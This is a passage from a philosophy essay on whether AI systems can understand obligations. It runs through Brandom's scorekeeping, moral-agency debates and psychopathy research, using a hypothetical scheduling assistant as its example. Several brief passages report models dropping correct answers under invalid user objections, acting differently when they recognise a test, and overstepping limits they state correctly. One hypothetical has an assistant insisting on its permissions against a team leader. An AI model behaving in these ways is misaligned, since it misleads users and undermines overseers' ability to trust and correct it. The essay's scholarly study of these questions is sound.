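Mira's score differs starting in the first row, because she already knew about the refusal. She would have counted the assistant as committed to a but never entitled to it. Brandom thinks there is no official scorer who could say whose version is right. Each participant keeps score from her own position, and if people settle their differences, they do so by talking further.

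His most ambitious claim is that the participants' attitudes institute the statuses. A theatre ticket entitles its holder to a seat because ushers admit people with tickets and turn others away. Likewise, on Brandom's view, there are commitments because people treat one another as committed and acknowledge commitments of their own. (Other philosophers trace such statuses to collective intentionality, the capacity to intend things together.)

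Even if attitudes create commitments, Brandom can deny that an office could commit its thermostat to keeping the room at 19 degrees just by treating it as having promised. His participants keep score on others as well as having others keep score on them, and the thermostat attributes nothing to anyone. For the same reason, he denies that one individual could have such commitments alone.

Two copies of the assistant could run the same code in two offices. In the first, the staff treat its messages as claims it has to answer for, while in the second they treat them as instrument readings. A functionalist who looks only at the program has to say that both copies understand the firm's rules equally well. Brandom can say that only the first copy is in a position to understand them, and even then only if it keeps score of the staff's commitments in return.

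### Commitment is not quite obligation

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, shows that commitment and entitlement do not correspond to obligation and permission in the way Brandom claimed. That correspondence would have made it easy to apply Brandom's account to deontic concepts.

Obligation implies permission, at least if obligations don't conflict. So if commitment implied obligation, and permission implied entitlement, then anyone committed to something would be entitled to it. But in the third row of the table, the assistant is committed to a claim it is no longer entitled to, so at least one of the two implications must fail. Laurier finds it implausible that permission implies entitlement, since being entitled to do something seems to require a reason for doing it, and people often have no reason to do what they are permitted to do. For instance, the assistant is permitted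 to recolour calendar entries even when it has no reason to.

Brandom also suggested that being committed to doing something could mean not being entitled not to do it, which copies the way obligation and permission define each other. Suppose the assistant has told Mira that it will leave the meeting alone and told Jonas that it will move it. Under the suggested definition, its commitment to leaving the meeting means that it isn't entitled to move it, and its commitment to moving it means that it isn't entitled to leave it. So it is entitled to neither, although Halden's refusal is an excellent reason to leave the meeting alone. Laurier points out that Brandom himself allows people with incompatible commitments to be entitled to one of them. (That is hard to square with his own definition of incompatibility, on which each commitment should cancel the entitlement to the other.)

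A commitment need not come with a reason to carry it out. In Laurier's example, a man who has said that he will kill his neighbour is committed to doing it, but his saying so gives him no ordinary reason to do it. Laurier doubts that commitment, as Brandom describes it, is a normative notion at all. He proposes to explain inference as a relation between entitlements and people's acknowledgements of their commitments, which gives reasons a larger role than Brandom's official account does.

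The objection implies that one can't infer the assistant's obligations from the score. The firm's rule forbids it to move client meetings whether or not it ever committed to leaving them alone, and it can commit itself to something forbidden, as it did with Jonas.

Scorekeeping can still explain what it is to understand a claim about an obligation. Someone understands "the assistant must not move the Halden meeting" if she knows that it commits the speaker to calling the move a violation, that the rule and the lack of consent would entitle him to say it, and that it is incompatible with "go ahead". In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom added an account of what "ought" is for. A bank employee might reason, "I'm going to work at the bank, so I shall wear a necktie." Anyone who endorses that reasoning for bank employees in general can say that they ought to wear neckties. A person could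 reason this way before she had the word "ought", but the word lets her state the pattern so that others can dispute it. On this account, an assistant that always left client meetings alone but could neither defend nor question the practice would be missing most of what "ought" means.

### Brandom on artificial intelligence

In the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom treated AI as a question about abilities rather than about whether thinking is manipulating symbols. A creature or a machine can do some things without language, such as telling red objects from green ones. Brandom asked whether an algorithm could combine such abilities into the ability to take part in what he calls an autonomous discursive practice, meaning a language game that someone could play even if she played no other.

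Brandom doubted it, mainly because of what speakers have to ignore. When Mira learns that Halden has refused, she revises a few of her beliefs and leaves the rest alone. Yet everything around her has endless relational properties she could have considered. For example, the Halden meeting has the property of being on the calendar while the director's fridge is running, and loses it when the fridge stops (an example adapted from the philosopher Jerry Fodor). Mira is right to ignore this property, but she can't have a policy of ignoring all such properties, because almost any of them could matter to some inference. Brandom argued that creatures without language can't even pick out most of these properties. So they can't have the ability to ignore the right ones, and an algorithm has nothing to build that ability from.

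Brandom argued against one way of building a speaker, which is to combine simpler operations that don't involve language. He also discussed training, which can turn simple abilities into complex ones without anyone being able to write down the steps in advance, and language models get their abilities from training. But a trained network is still a very long series of arithmetical operations, none of which involves language. Either the network doesn't really talk, or talking can be decomposed in the way Brandom thought implausible, though nobody designed the decomposition. His argument alone doesn't show which is true.

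### Whether language models are playing

Philosophers who start from Brandom have reached opposite conclusions about language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose his theory as the best available account of meaning in these systems. If meaning came from representing the world, they argue, a model that learns only from text would produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Meaning based on inferential roles doesn't require contact with the world. Brandom's theory also leaves open whether a model has a mind, because it explains mental content through language and not the other way round.

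Arai and Tsugawa connect the normative side of Brandom's theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers then train the language model towards high scores. Training the reward model minimizes the average of the loss −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is its score for the answer people preferred, r_l is its score for the other one, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.69 if both answers get the same score, and falls to about 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2. So if raters consistently prefer answers that admit a mistake to answers that deny one, the language model will tend to admit mistakes.

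This is a kind of human approval and disapproval, but it falls short of scorekeeping because the formula records only which answer people preferred, not what the model is committed to afterwards. The appeal to intuition is also weak. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, defends the conclusion that Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive, and rejects the reply that conceptual roles are enough to supply meaning.

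Ryan Simonelli makes a more direct case in *Sapience Without Sentience* (2026), where sapience is the ability to grasp concepts and sentience is conscious awareness. Simonelli argues that if grasping a concept is mastering the inferential role of an expression, then training on text could in principle be enough to grasp concepts, and a model could understand what it writes without feeling anything. On this view, an assistant that drew all the right inferences with "must not" would have the concept.

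The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues the opposite, and Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends its argument. Both rely on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. When adults correct a child, they treat her as answerable for what she said, and she learns to treat herself that way. Developers only adjust a model until its output has the right statistical patterns, so when the model gives reasons or retracts a claim, it simulates assertion. Sambrotta calls these outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but nobody there to take on the commitment. He rejects the suggestion that models are like small children who have partly learned to assert, because he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm, one about which words go together.

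Children are also trained through reinforcement, and whatever happens in a child's brain is presumably as free of commitments as the arithmetic in a network, so the contrast between the two is less clear than it looks. Brandom's own test is what part someone plays, once trained, in holding others to commitments and being held to them, and a description of the training doesn't settle that.

Sambrotta also rejects the idea that a model asserts things as a proxy, because usually no identifiable person stands behind what it writes. That may be true of a general chatbot, but a firm does stand behind the scheduling assistant. If the assistant tells Halden that the meeting will stay on Tuesday, Halden can hold the firm to that, much as if a receptionist had said it. So the assistant can change the score, though possibly only the firm's.

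Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to test whether a model takes on commitments of its own. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should generally be free to choose, that such companions can offer "genuine comfort" but carry risks, and that regulation was better than a ban. He then asked it to reconsider, using harsher terms such as "manipulative targeting". The model accepted that companies may exploit lonely people but kept its conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Muhammad objects that it never revised what it had said about free choice, though manipulation makes a choice less free.

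In his third prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. The model wrote that there was a "significant tension" with its earlier claims and that bans would become more defensible if the harm was severe and widespread. But it never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would look like without making one.

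One conversation with one model can't show much, and the result could also be due to the studies being hypothetical. A careful person told to suppose that a study found harm isn't entitled to assert that it did, so she has no reason to withdraw her claim outright. She should say what she would withdraw if the study existed, which is roughly what Claude did. Muhammad anticipates something like this and replies that the model's caution lets it discuss defeat without ever committing itself to the claim that would defeat its own. A fairer test would give the model real evidence, such as Halden's actual email, and check whether it drops its claim and everything it had inferred from that claim.

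Muhammad also discusses the objection that people hedge in the same way. He answers that others can remind a person of what she said last week and make her revise it, and that she is then bound by the revision. He thinks that with the model, readers supply the continuity themselves.

The other half of scorekeeping is responding to other people's breaches. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, studied what models expect to happen when someone breaks a social norm. They call the expectations that govern these reactions metanorms. The models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did, and underestimated how often people prefer restraint. *Beyond Right and Wrong* notes that doing nothing is the most common response in most social settings and is often appropriate. The models also grouped anger, contempt and disgust together more tightly than people do.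 An assistant with these expectations might make a formal complaint about Jonas's room booking where Mira would let it go. It would be keeping score badly, but it would still be taking part in the practice, as a tactless colleague does.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks the whole dispute depends on one's theory of meaning. Some theories require speakers to have communicative intentions, others require causal links to the world or a biological function, and Brandom's requires a place in a social practice. Their defenders mostly agree about what models do, so Leighton recommends starting there and adding a theory's further conditions only where they help to explain something. If a user asks about Paris and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a model changes its answer and the two can carry on. That is enough for the model to take part in coordinating people's beliefs and actions.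 But Leighton thinks current models are only sensitive to norms, meaning that they track and adjust to them. They are not responsible under norms, because they don't recognise themselves as bound by them. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who build and use the system.

Choosing a framework doesn't settle the matter, since Simonelli and Sambrotta both start from Brandom and still disagree. Brandom combined two ideas, that concepts are inferential roles and that social practice gives expressions those roles. Simonelli's argument relies on the first idea and Sambrotta's on the second. The difference matters for language models because they can handle inferences very well but have at best an unclear place in the practice.

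### Can a system that nobody can punish be committed?

In an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) argues that machines have no place in the practice. Using language requires the ability to follow its rules, and people learn to follow rules because others hold them responsible, through blame and punishment for mistakes and also through praise. On this argument, machines can't appreciate punishment or reward, so nobody can hold them responsible, and they aren't genuine language users.

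The argument depends largely on what "appreciate" means. If it means changing one's behaviour in response, language models qualify, because training with human feedback changes their behaviour. If it means suffering, the premise is probably true of today's systems, but the argument then needs a reason why commitment requires the capacity to suffer.

The best reply comes from Brandom's discussion of sanctions in *Making It Explicit*. He imagined a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf of the right kind. The others might beat anyone who enters without one, or they might bar him from the weekly festival, which is a sanction that changes what he is entitled to do. Assertion can work like this. When the boy in the fable has cried wolf too often, people stop treating his word as a reason to believe anything. Mira could do the same to the assistant by refusing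 to accept its claims about consent unless it attaches the client's email. Even if the assistant felt nothing, it would lose a standing it used to have, and Jonas could no longer justify a room booking by citing what it says.

A critic can answer that people also stop trusting a faulty thermometer, and nobody thinks they are sanctioning it. The difference between sanctioning and merely ceasing to trust must lie in how the one who lost trust responds. A colleague who has lost people's trust knows that the burden of proof is now on her. She brings evidence, such as an email, without being asked, and she protests if someone wrongly refuses to believe her. An assistant that reliably did these things because its standing had changed would be hard to compare with a thermometer.

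Leighton doubts that current models could sustain commitments over time. If a user corrects a model and then starts a new conversation, it may make the same mistake again, and giving it a memory doesn't help unless it treats what it retrieves as binding. It would have to identify its earlier claims as its own, let them constrain what it does later, and reconcile any conflicts between them. An engineer could treat these requirements as a specification. The assistant already keeps a log of every change, and the log could also hold its claims and withdrawals, with a check before each new message. Leighton says that the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it, but also that the analysis covers only current architectures, and it is difficult to maintain both claims. If a system met all these requirements over months of office work, most of the reasons given for denying that it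 has commitments would no longer apply.

Even so, somebody has to make amends to Halden after a mistake, and the assistant has no money and no job to lose. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes current systems as being in a "no-man's land", because they are capable and goal-directed but not clearly competent enough to govern themselves within human practices. That makes it hard to hold either the systems or their makers responsible. One proposed remedy was to give robots their own legal status. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts how hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against a resolution on "electronic personality", which was meant as a way of assigning liability. Legal liability is different from commitment, though, since a child can make and break a promise long before anyone could sue her.

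### Whether the obstacle is political

Some philosophers think that no technical barrier prevents engineers from giving models the attitudes they lack, but that engineers have good reason not to, because a system with such attitudes would have a claim to something like the status of a person, and its owners want a tool. Their argument starts from how people understand each other. When people say that Jonas believes the meeting is on Thursday, they predict where he will go, but they also treat him as answerable for that belief and open to correction if he is wrong. They apply the same standards to their own thinking when they catch themselves in a mistake. On this view, models still do badly at much of understanding others and monitoring themselves because they don't regulate themselves or anyone else by a sense of what is correct.

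The argument is close to work on mindshaping, the idea that people become intelligible to one another by training each other to meet shared norms. Tadeusz Zawidzki has championed this idea. In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) considers what would happen if people shaped a social robot this way. The robot might come to regulate itself by norms, but Dorsch warns that trying to make artificial agents morally responsible could destabilise people's own moral practices.

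The political explanation is somewhat plausible in the office example. If the assistant kept score fully, it would object when Jonas ignored a refusal, and it might insist on its permission to move internal meetings if a team leader tried to revoke it. Few firms would pay for a calendar program that did this. But the claim that there is no technical obstacle is largely a guess, since it is hard to know how difficult something is before anyone has seriously tried it. Developers also train models to admit errors and refuse some requests, which look like parts of the missing attitudes, without granting the models any status. Models may be able to have the attitudes without the status, or these behaviors may be only outward signs of the attitudes.

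If standing is part of understanding, then the staff partly decide whether the assistant understands "must not", and examining the program could not settle the question. Functionalists find this absurd, because a change in office policy shouldn't be able to give a program a concept or take one away. A defender of Brandom can reply that legal chess moves also depend on how people treat them, since nobody could make one before people treated anything as a move. But a castaway who has learned chess still understands it with nobody to play against, and Brandom's defenders need to explain why an assistant couldn't understand a rule in the same way.

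## The view that understanding an obligation means responding to the reasons for it

The castaway could also still understand why people should keep their promises, even with nobody left to make promises to. Some philosophers hold that understanding an obligation consists in grasping why it holds. Suppose Halden has planned its afternoon around the meeting time it agreed with the firm. Mira sees that this makes it wrong to move the meeting, and she can take it into account when she decides what to do. A temp who has memorised "never move Halden" may leave the meeting alone just as reliably, but without grasping why moving it would be wrong.

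On this view, the assistant understands the rule only if its behaviour depends on the considerations that make an act required or forbidden. Responding only to a stored verdict, a penalty or somebody's say-so isn't enough. A functionalist could accept this as a further detail of the role a norm has to play. But some philosophers add that the agent must care, at least a little, about what it ought to do, which is much more controversial.

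### Understanding why as a set of abilities

Alison Hills gave an influential account of this kind of understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She tied understanding why something is so to six abilities, which Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, uses to assess AI systems. Let p be "the assistant must not move the Halden meeting without consent" and let q be the explanation, "Halden has arranged its afternoon around the agreed time". To understand why p, the assistant would have to be able to do the following:

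1. Follow the explanation when someone else gives it. If Mira explains q, the assistant should see why telling Halden afterwards wouldn't be good enough.
2. Explain p in its own words, without just repeating the rule sheet.
3. Conclude p from q. If it knows about Halden's afternoon but has never seen the rule sheet, it should still work out that it must not move the meeting.
4. Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case. A job candidate has taken the afternoon off for an interview at three. He isn't a client and no rule mentions him, but the assistant should conclude that it must ask him before moving the interview.
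5. Give the right explanation when told p. The answer is Halden's afternoon, not how much Halden pays.
6. Give the right explanation in the similar case. If someone tells the assistant that it must not move the interview, it should mention the candidate's afternoon and not cite the rule about clients.

A language model's training text contains many explanations of why people should respect appointments, so the first two abilities are weak evidence. The fourth and sixth are better evidence, because the tester can invent a case that nobody has written about. She could also test whether the model recognizes when the reason no longer applies. For example, the calendar might have an entry called "Halden (provisional)" that Halden has never heard of. Nobody has arranged an afternoon around it, so the reason for leaving it alone is missing, even though the wording of the rule might cover it.

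Hills wanted to explain why people readily take a stranger's word for the time of a train, while it seems wrong to rely only on a stranger's word for whether eating meat is wrong. Even if the stranger is right and the listener comes to know it, she doesn't yet understand why. Gudmunsen (2023) raises a similar worry about machines in *Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many such systems would take their moral views from others (moral deference) and so would not be responsible for what they do. An assistant that got all its views about clients from its developers would seem to be in this position. Children also start by deferring to their parents, though, so it matters more whether an agent can later assess a new case without being told the answer.

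Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. Sometimes people simply know that something is wrong. In one example, Huckleberry Finn has grown up believing that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he protects Jim instead. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck responds to what makes protecting Jim right, though he believes he is doing wrong. Semler accepts that Huck responds to moral reasons but denies that he understands morality well enough to deserve praise. If that is correct, an agent can respond to a reason without being able to explain it. A language model could do the opposite and explain a reason perfectly without responding to it.

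The reasons view faces a further difficulty specific to obligations. Raz's soldier thinks he must obey the order to take the van whatever its merits. Likewise, an employee can understand that she has to name files in a certain way without knowing why the firm wants this. A defender of the reasons view can say that she does grasp a reason, namely that the firm is entitled to settle such things. But an assistant could grasp that much about the rule on client meetings and still not know what to do about the job candidate. So one can understand that a rule is binding without understanding its purpose, and the abilities Hills describes mostly test whether someone understands the purpose.

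### Whether "I ought to" has to move anyone

Someone might have all six abilities and not care at all about meeting her obligations. Judgment internalists hold that sincerely judging "I ought to do this" carries some motivation to do it, though other motives may outweigh it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to do what is right. They point to the amoralist, who judges correctly what she ought to do and feels no inclination to do it. The experienced employee who moved a client's meeting to suit her lunch need not be an amoralist, since she may have felt some reluctance.

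If internalism is true, an assistant that explains consent very well but has no inclination to ask for it doesn't really judge that it ought to ask. We can't infer anything about its understanding from this indifference if externalism is true.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith replied that the amoralist uses "ought" only in inverted commas. When she says that she ought to apologise, she means something like "this is what people call obligatory". Smith compared her to someone blind from birth who has a device attached to her skin that lets her name colours reliably. It is at least debatable whether this person has the concept of red, so using a word reliably doesn't prove mastery of the concept.

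Smith also had a positive argument for internalism. If Mira becomes convinced that she should ask Halden before moving the meeting, and she is a good person, she will normally become motivated to ask. Internalists can explain this simply by saying that the motivation comes with the judgment. An externalist has to say that Mira has a standing desire to do whatever is right, and wants to ask Halden only because asking is right. Smith thought this misdescribed good people, who care about Halden directly. His internalism is fairly mild, because it allows that a depressed person, for example, may judge that she ought to do something and feel no motivation to do it. He counts her as practically irrational but accepts that she has the concept.

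David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can imagine an amoralist, someone who regards moral demands as real, and not just as conventional, but remains unmoved by them. She might think that everyone around her is wrong about what morality requires, in which case she can't mean "what people call obligatory" when she says "obligatory". Brink also thought that her question, "Why should I care?", deserves an answer, and that philosophers who declare her impossible avoid giving one.

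This reply seriously weakens the inverted-commas account, but it assumes that we can clearly imagine the amoralist, which internalists deny. Ralph Wedgwood proposed an explanation of the link to motivation that doesn't require settling what we can imagine first. In *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), he argued that the concept expressed by the practical "ought" is fixed by its role in practical reasoning. Someone who accepts "I ought to ask Halden now" is committed to planning to do so, just as someone who accepts "the office is open and the phones work" is committed to "the office is open". On this view, an amoralist could understand the word, but would be making a mistake in reasoning.

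Wedgwood's account suits the practical "ought" better than reports of what a rule demands. A visiting auditor who doesn't plan to log anything herself can still say that the firm's staff must log every change. And an employee can believe that a rule forbids an act but that she ought to do it anyway, because someone is in hospital. Neither misunderstands the rule. So even if Wedgwood is right, the assistant could understand what the firm forbids without being motivated to comply. It might only lack the thought that it ought, all things considered, to leave the meeting alone.

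### Whether psychopathic offenders know what is wrong

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of empathy and remorse, may be real amoralists. If they know what is wrong and don't care, Brink's amoralist exists. If they don't grasp moral wrongness, internalists can say that their indifference is what we should expect from people who lack the concept.

James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task designed for children, which *Psychopaths and blame* describes. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. They treat the first as a breach of convention and the second as a moral wrong. Blair told stories of both kinds to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals and asked, among other things, whether each act would still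 be wrong if an authority permitted it. The psychopathic patients tended not to distinguish the two kinds. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as wrong even with permission. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when they explained why something was wrong.

Each group had only ten people, so the result needed replication. The error may also have been strategic, because patients who hope for release have an incentive to condemn everything, as Blair himself recognised. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prison inmates in a way that removed the benefit of condemning everything. They gave the inmates a list of 16 acts, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to say which. An inmate's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, though IQ and some components of the psychopathy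 score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

This is a better study than Blair's, but it can't rule out Smith's explanation, since an inmate could sort the list by recalling what other people condemn. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports an experiment that addressed this by asking some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathy only affected people's knowledge of what society thinks, it should relate to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that both this knowledge and personal standards matter.

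Other studies have mixed results. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, report what externalists would predict. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) found that psychopathy affected judgments about causing emotional distress, which standard dilemmas had not tested separately. It suggests that people can answer those dilemmas by reasoning about abstract principles without the normal emotional response. Semler adds that researchers don't know whether psychopathic people believe the moral judgments they report. This evidence neither shows that psychopaths lack the concept of moral wrongness nor provides a clear case of the amoralist.

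### Doing wrong and being responsible for it

Semler describes a chatbot that does Blair's sorting perfectly. When asked, it classifies breaking a promise as a moral violation and offering the left hand in a handshake as a conventional one. Yet it might fail to notice when a user mentions in passing that he plans to break a promise. Semler argues that moral competence takes more than sorting, and distinguishes two kinds of moral agent:

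- A deontic moral agent can do wrong. It must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts.
- A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for doing wrong. It must, in addition, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but it does nothing wrong because it has no moral concepts. A toddler who refuses to share his toys also does nothing wrong if he only ever shares them to get more playtime. An older child who punches a classmate does wrong, but she isn't fully responsible for it. Semler says the same of psychopaths, assuming that they know which acts are wrong but can't properly appreciate the reasons.

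One argument for the distinction starts from single acts. If someone forces a man to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, even though he isn't responsible for it. Semler argues that since an act can be wrong without anyone being responsible for it, there can also be agents whose wrong acts are all of this kind. The inference is open to question, because the coerced man is normally responsible for what he does, and one might think that only such people can do wrong. Semler replies that this would make wrongdoing depend on a more sophisticated capacity that the agent isn't using.

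Given this distinction, the employee can have the concept of obligation, and break the rule about file names, without understanding why the firm made it. So the reasons view may better explain what makes an agent answerable for breaking a rule than what it takes to have the concept of obligation.

Semler thinks current AI systems are not deontic agents because they lack mental states, though whether they lack them is a separate dispute. Semler also argues that they would fall short even with mental states, because they have only minimal moral competence. On this account, responding to moral reasons means noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as moral reasons, and changing one's behaviour because of them. Semler grants that chatbots do the first to some extent. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids people only because it avoids all obstacles does the first in a much weaker sense.

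The second part is the main problem. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, so Semler argues that a chatbot, at best, declines to write something sexist because people would rate it badly. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbot would have given them. Similarly, a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him is not acting for a moral reason.

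That last point is true, but it shows less than it seems to. If Mira's parents had raised her to despise clients, she might now move their meetings without a second thought, but that doesn't show that she fails to respond to Halden's interests today. Whether a trained agent responds to reasons depends on how it behaves when the facts of a case change, not on how it would have turned out after a different upbringing. Queloz (2025) points out in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that what developers train a model to do is little evidence of how it does it. A model could have learned to get good ratings by tracking what makes answers good. Semler replies that children eventually learn to reflect critically on the principles they grew up with, while pattern recognition and human feedback don't seem to give machines that ability. This claim is about what the training produces, so we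 have to check it by examining the trained systems.

Here Semler's evidence is mixed and partly out of date, since the thesis is from January 2025. In one experiment, researchers gave language models a test of moral development in which people resolve a dilemma and rank the considerations that bear on it. GPT-4 reached the highest stage, which the researchers compared to the level of graduate students. Semler is rightly cautious about this result, because the test is well known and the training data probably included similar material. Naming a consideration also doesn't show that the model used it to resolve the dilemma.

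In another experiment, models that had answered difficult questions correctly often abandoned their answers when a user objected, even when the objection was invalid. This bears directly on the abilities Hills describes. If the assistant explains why it must ask Halden and then agrees with Jonas's bad argument that it needn't, its grasp of the explanation was weak. Semler also cites studies in which models failed at multiplying long numbers and at other problems with many steps. These studies are weaker evidence about current systems, which have improved greatly at such reasoning. The latest model in the thesis is OpenAI's o1, and Semler could cite only a few early studies of it.

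### Acting from a principle when it stops being convenient

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, assess recent models much more favourably. They ask whether an AI system without conscious experience could be a person in the sense used in John Rawls's political philosophy. One of Rawls's conditions is a capacity for a sense of justice. People with a sense of justice understand and apply the principles of justice, and normally act from them, not merely in accordance with them.

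Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that understanding and applying principles are cognitive skills that a machine could have. On their reading of Rawls, an agent acts from a principle if it is reliably disposed to act on it, even when breaking it would benefit the agent, and regardless of what, if anything, this feels like. Acting from a principle looks harder than applying one because it seems to depend on an inner motive. But they think Rawls needed the idea to exclude people who cooperate only while it suits them, and who can be identified by how they behave when circumstances change.

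Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that nobody can verify such motives in humans. Kant thought people can't be sure even of their own. But with machines, researchers can run the same system through many versions of a situation. For example, they could put it in the majority in one vote and in the minority in another, and check whether it respects the principle both times. They can also intervene on a model's internal states to see which premises affect its conclusion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a model might behave differently because it recognises a test, and that the reasoning it writes down doesn't always cause what it does.

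They claim that frontier models "already exhibit considerable normative competence". They say these models can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, apply general commitments to particular situations, and govern their behaviour by long documents that describe values, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They also say the models' judgments vary less with the wording of a case than those of typical people do. But in one of the studies they cite, people rated models' moral reasoning as at least as good as human reasoning when the relevant features of a case were clear, and as worse when they weren't. The assistant will usually face cases where they aren't clear, since nobody will tell it that a job candidate's having taken the afternoon off is relevant.

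Personal verdicts aside, Semler disagrees with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar less than their conclusions suggest. On both accounts, a moral agent need not be conscious, artificial moral agents are possible in principle, and current systems lack the full capacity. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that developers would have to build it deliberately. The two accounts differ mainly over what it takes to act for a moral reason. Semler requires the system to treat the reason as a moral reason, while Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require only a sufficiently robust disposition.

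Robustness alone seems too weak. The assistant without access rights to client meetings is as robust as possible, but it doesn't respond to any reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar include software that intercepts forbidden actions among the mechanisms that could make a machine's commitment robust. Such software may make the machine safer, but it seems closer to withholding access rights than to a commitment.

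Raz's idea of excluded reasons suggests a better test. The assistant's behaviour should stay the same however much the director wants the slot, but it should change if Halden's contact is in hospital and nobody can reach him. An assistant that handled both kinds of case correctly in many unfamiliar situations would be responding to the reasons for the rule in a fairly full sense, whether or not it labelled them "moral". The test would have to include real tasks, since agents can overstep limits they state correctly.

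### Whether norms form a system that a model can learn

Even a model that could respond to reasons would have to learn what the reasons are. Queloz argues that this learning is harder with norms than with facts. He starts from a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model could use what it knows to fill gaps in its training text and correct mistakes.

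Queloz illustrates how this works with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x. Suppose someone knows that it isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. She can work out that the right-hand column is empty without being told. Facts often support one another like this, so a learner can infer many that she was never told.

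Values may not support one another in the same way. Queloz draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many distinct values, that some inherently conflict, and that no common scale or general ranking settles the conflicts. Suppose Halden asks the assistant why the director, Halden's contact at the firm, missed a meeting. The director simply forgot. Honesty requires a truthful answer, loyalty to the director requires discretion, and neither value determines how much weight to give the other.

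A conflict between duties also differs from a contradiction between factual beliefs, because it is no reason to doubt either duty. If the calendar lists the same meeting at three and at four, one entry must be wrong. But the assistant may really have both a duty to be honest and a duty to be discreet. Even after it has chosen discretion, the duty to be honest still gives it a reason for regret or for making amends. A model that resolved every such conflict by discarding one of the duties would therefore be mistaken about morality.

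If Queloz is right, one might expect models to reason less well about norms than about facts. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' reasoning about norms with their reasoning about knowledge and belief, and found that neither was consistently harder. This is only an indirect test of his argument, because it examined patterns of inference, such as the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", rather than the weighing of conflicting values. The drop in quality when the relevant features of a case are unclear fits his argument better, though it could have other explanations.

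His argument also allows for a good deal of order. An act can't be both forbidden and permitted under the same consistent set of rules, whatever the right balance between honesty and loyalty. And if Halden's plans count against moving a meeting, a job candidate's plans presumably count against moving an interview, unless there is a relevant difference. Hills's fourth ability relies on this local order and doesn't require all values to fit together. Most of the assistant's decisions are local in this way. People, too, learn about obligation from parents and neighbours who contradict each other and themselves, so a lack of system can't make understanding impossible.

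A model can also learn about the conflicts themselves. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model trained on a large collection of values, rights and duties. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. Queloz accepts that this represents the conflict and could remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But the training data came from GPT-4, so a relevance score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention that value. The score doesn't show how important the value is to the person who has to decide.

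Queloz thinks that no adviser could close this gap. Someone with a complete account of what the relevant considerations recommend still has to ask what she should do, and only she can answer that. He has in mind people who take advice from a machine, but the scheduling assistant answers Halden's email itself. If it doesn't judge whether honesty or discretion matters more here, its reply settles the conflict without anyone having judged that. The firm could have it pass such emails to Mira, but the assistant would first have to recognise which emails contain a conflict that it shouldn't settle.

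## The view that machines lack the intentionality that norms require

John Searle would say that the assistant can't judge whether honesty or discretion matters more, however well it writes to Halden, because it has no thoughts about honesty, the director or anything else. In his view, it lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. Mira's belief that Halden has refused is about Halden. The calendar entry "Halden, 3 pm" is also about Halden, but only because people read it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality derived. Mira's belief doesn't seem to need a reader, and they call its intentionality original.

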